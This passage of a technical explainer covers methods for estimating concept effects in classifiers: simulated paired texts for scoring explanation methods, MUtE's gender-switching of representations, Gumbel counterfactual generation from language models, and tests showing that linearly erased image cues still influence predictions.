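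GPT-4o then writes both interviews from the same template and the same invented background facts, with random word choice turned off. Swapping only James's pronouns would have left him in psychiatry. In these pairs, changing gender can also change whatever gender influences, so they measure gender's total effect in the simulated world.

Toker and colleagues used the pairs to score methods that explain a classifier's answers. Their error score averages three distances like those in CEBaB, and 0 is perfect. They added an *order score*, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of a class. A perfect order score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The results below are for the disease data.

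| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity judged by a fine-tuned model | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual texts written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Matching finds a real text that already has the changed value, as the baseline did with the restaurant reviews, and it again did better than erasure. LEACE's order score was no better than guessing, although its average covers only the three fine-tuned models whose vectors the researchers could edit, while the other averages cover five. LEACE was more useful for an overall ranking of symptoms. In the fine-tuned DeBERTa model, its top three included two of the three symptoms with the largest true effects, which were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness.

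Toker and colleagues did not use LEACE on the other two datasets, which include gender. They consider erasing gender ill-defined as an estimate of its effect, because changing someone's gender replaces one value with another, and neither value is an absence. By contrast, erasing "headache" has a natural meaning, because a patient can have no headache.

Researchers could still measure the effect of gender with the paired texts. In the job data, changing gender moved DeBERTa's probabilities by a total of 0.43 across the classes and GPT-4o's by 0.21, compared with an effect of 0.37 built into the simulation. DeBERTa had learned the link between gender and outcome from this data, while GPT-4o had not been trained on it.

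References of this kind depend on the equations, which simplify the world. Toker and colleagues reply that they are testing explanations of a model, and that a model's behaviour is real even when its inputs are artificial. The texts must also express their intended values, but human annotators found only 84.7% of these in the personal statements.

The choice of reference can change which method performs best. On the restaurant reviews, rewriting texts with a language model had worked better than matching, but here it worked worse. Toker and colleagues argue that both people and language models make small edits to the original, so testing on the reviews favored methods that imitate human editing. Part of the difference may also come from how a counterfactual is defined, since a small edit holds fixed the rest of the text, which a structural counterfactual can change.

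### Making a counterfactual vector

Paired texts are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compute the second vector directly. In 2024 Lemberger and Saillenfest showed that erasure can be a halfway step, given a structural causal model and Gaussian distributions. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, drops the Gaussian assumption. The method uses one reversible function for each gender, f_w for women and f_m for men, chosen so that the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. Applying the right function erases gender. To switch a woman's vector x, it applies her function and then reverses the men's:

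erased vector = f_w(x)

switched vector = f_m⁻¹(f_w(x))

A woman's vector and its male counterpart thus share a single erased vector.

In a hypothetical example where each vector is a single number, women average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and men average −2 with a standard deviation of 2. Each group's function subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. A woman at 4 is one standard deviation above the women's average, so her erased value is 1. Her switched value is 0, because a man one standard deviation above the men's average is at −2 + 2 = 0. An existing classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.4 + 0.05x for a value x.

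| Vector | Value | Probability of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.60 |
| Switched | 0 | 0.40 |
| Erased | 1 | 0.45 |
| Erased, with 2 added for everyone | 3 | 0.55 |

Switching lowers the probability by 0.20 and erasing lowers it by 0.15. The second figure means little, because adding 2 to everyone's erased value hides gender just as well but reduces the drop to 0.05 (last row). The switched value is still 0, because reversing the men's function subtracts the 2.

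Switching is also ambiguous, because a different pair of functions could match a woman one standard deviation above her group's average with a man one standard deviation *below* his. She would then move to −4, and the probability of "nurse" would fall to 0.20. If the distributions are symmetric, the switched women would still look exactly like men as a group, so no classifier could identify the right matching. Saillenfest resolves this by assuming that switching gender should mostly shift a vector along the line between the two group averages, as it appears to do in many language models.

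The method also needs a causal assumption. The switched women must have the same distribution as the men, including the same mix of professions. If 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, switching has to give most of the female nurses a different profession. As with LEACE, whether that is right depends on why gender and profession are correlated.

In practice, the method rotates all the vectors, adjusts each coordinate so that its distribution within each gender is roughly normal, and repeats these steps. It uses a different function for each gender, so when a new vector's gender is unknown, a classifier predicts it. In tests on artificial data, the vectors that the classifier got wrong moved in roughly the opposite direction to the correct one.

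Saillenfest tested both erasure and switching on BERT vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios. Erasure cut the TPR gap from 0.164 to 0.091 but lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2%. For switching, training a classifier on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 gender-switched counterparts cut the gap from 0.171 to 0.105, while accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Training on both versions teaches the classifier to predict the same profession regardless of gender, and it can then be used on unedited vectors. Erasure did more to equalise how often the classifier predicted each profession for women and men.

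### Turning edited vectors back into text

A reader can't tell from a vector of several hundred numbers what else an edit has changed. Some models can reconstruct a text from its vector, and in 2025 Avitan and colleagues used this ability to turn linear edits into readable counterfactuals. Saillenfest did the same with 628 short biographies, using vectors from the GTR text encoder, and compared each result with the original biography after its gendered words had been swapped by rule.

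| Edit | Pronouns and titles with the new gender | Word overlap with the rule-based text (BLEU, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None: vector of the rule-based text itself | 98% | 78.7 |
| Shift between group averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |

Linear optimal transport also matches the spread of the two groups while moving the representations as little as possible. The two linear edits often changed the gender in only part of a biography. One edited biography began with "He" but later mentioned "her BA in Mathematics Education". MUtE switched the gender throughout that biography, but it also moved the person's college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented a university in Pennsylvania for the doctorate.

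Saillenfest argues that the linear edits score well on overlap because they change too little. That seems right for their pronouns, but MUtE's low score is still a weakness, since the first row shows that a text can have the right gender and keep far more of its wording. Part of the loss may come from the reconstruction model, which was not trained on vectors like the edited ones. The moved college is still an unintended change that a test of pronouns alone would miss.

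In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) studied side effects in text that a model generates itself. Editing a model and generating text again is an intervention, and it produces a new, unrelated sample. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense is the text the model would have generated on a particular occasion if the edit had already been in place.

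To answer this, they treat the model as adding random noise to each word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. Suppose "she" scores 2.0 and "he" 1.0, with noise of 0.1 and 0.8. The model chooses "she", by 2.1 to 1.8. If an edit gives both words a score of 1.5 and the noise stays the same, the model chooses "he", by 2.3 to 1.6. The noise can't be observed in a finished text, so their algorithm draws noise values that would have led the original model to write that text, and reuses them in the edited model.

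They generated such counterfactuals for GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and found that edits aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender. Many edits in this field rest on the *linear subspace hypothesis*, which holds that a model encodes a concept such as gender in a particular linear subspace of its vectors. In this tradition, which includes Guerner and colleagues' geometric work on causal probing, an experimenter can project out the part of a vector inside the subspace and keep the rest. The side effects suggest that this separates the concept from other information less cleanly than the geometry implies.

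These counterfactuals also depend on an assumption about the random noise in how a model samples its words. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two accounts of this sampling can predict the same results for every intervention but different counterfactual versions of a given text. They chose their form of noise because it reproduces the model's probabilities and has long been used to study human choice, but no experiment on the model's outputs could confirm it.

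### A hidden cue that still affects the decision

An exact reference is easier to build for images, because a researcher can paste the same object onto a different background. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did this with two standard datasets. In one, water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. In the other, the type of car correlates with the scene and with a nearby object. They paired each image with a matching version without the cue and used the classifier's output on that version as the reference.

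They measured separately whether a cue was readable and whether it still affected the prediction. To test readability, they trained a linear probe on the classifier's last vector before its output. To measure the remaining effect, they divided the distance between the edited and cue-free predictions by the distance between the original and cue-free predictions. This *residual* is 1 if the edit had no effect and 0 if it fully restored the cue-free prediction.

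| Edit | Probe accuracy for the cue | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| INLP, at the cue's location | 51.8% | 0.31 |
| LEACE, at the cue's location | 50.9% | 0.28 |
| LEACE, everywhere | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Vectors copied from the cue-free image | 55.2% | 0.19 |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 0.16 |

Chance was 50%, so LEACE had hidden the cue from a linear probe almost perfectly. Yet the prediction's distance from the cue-free answer was still more than a quarter of what it had been originally. Copying vectors from the matching image left the cue slightly more readable but brought the prediction closer to the cue-free answer. Evidence Reset, which Wang and Lu propose, did so too. It predicts the cue-free vectors from the rest of the image and chooses a suitable layer for each image.

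Wang and Lu fitted INLP and LEACE on data in which the cue and the label were balanced, so the usual explanation for poor erasure, a correlation between the attribute and the main task, should matter less here. They suggest instead that the cue's influence survives in non-linear form or has already spread to other parts of the network. In a related experiment, they replaced the vectors at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect in early layers, but typically little of it beyond roughly 60% of the network's depth, because the cue had by then affected the vectors elsewhere.

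The residual may overstate how much of the cue's influence remained, because it measures distance from the right answer and so also counts any damage that an edit does to other information. LEACE did some of this damage. Accuracy on images where the cue agreed with the label fell from 98.2% to 96.2% when the researchers applied LEACE at the cue's location, and to 95.4% when they applied it everywhere. They did not test whether a non-linear probe could still detect the cue.
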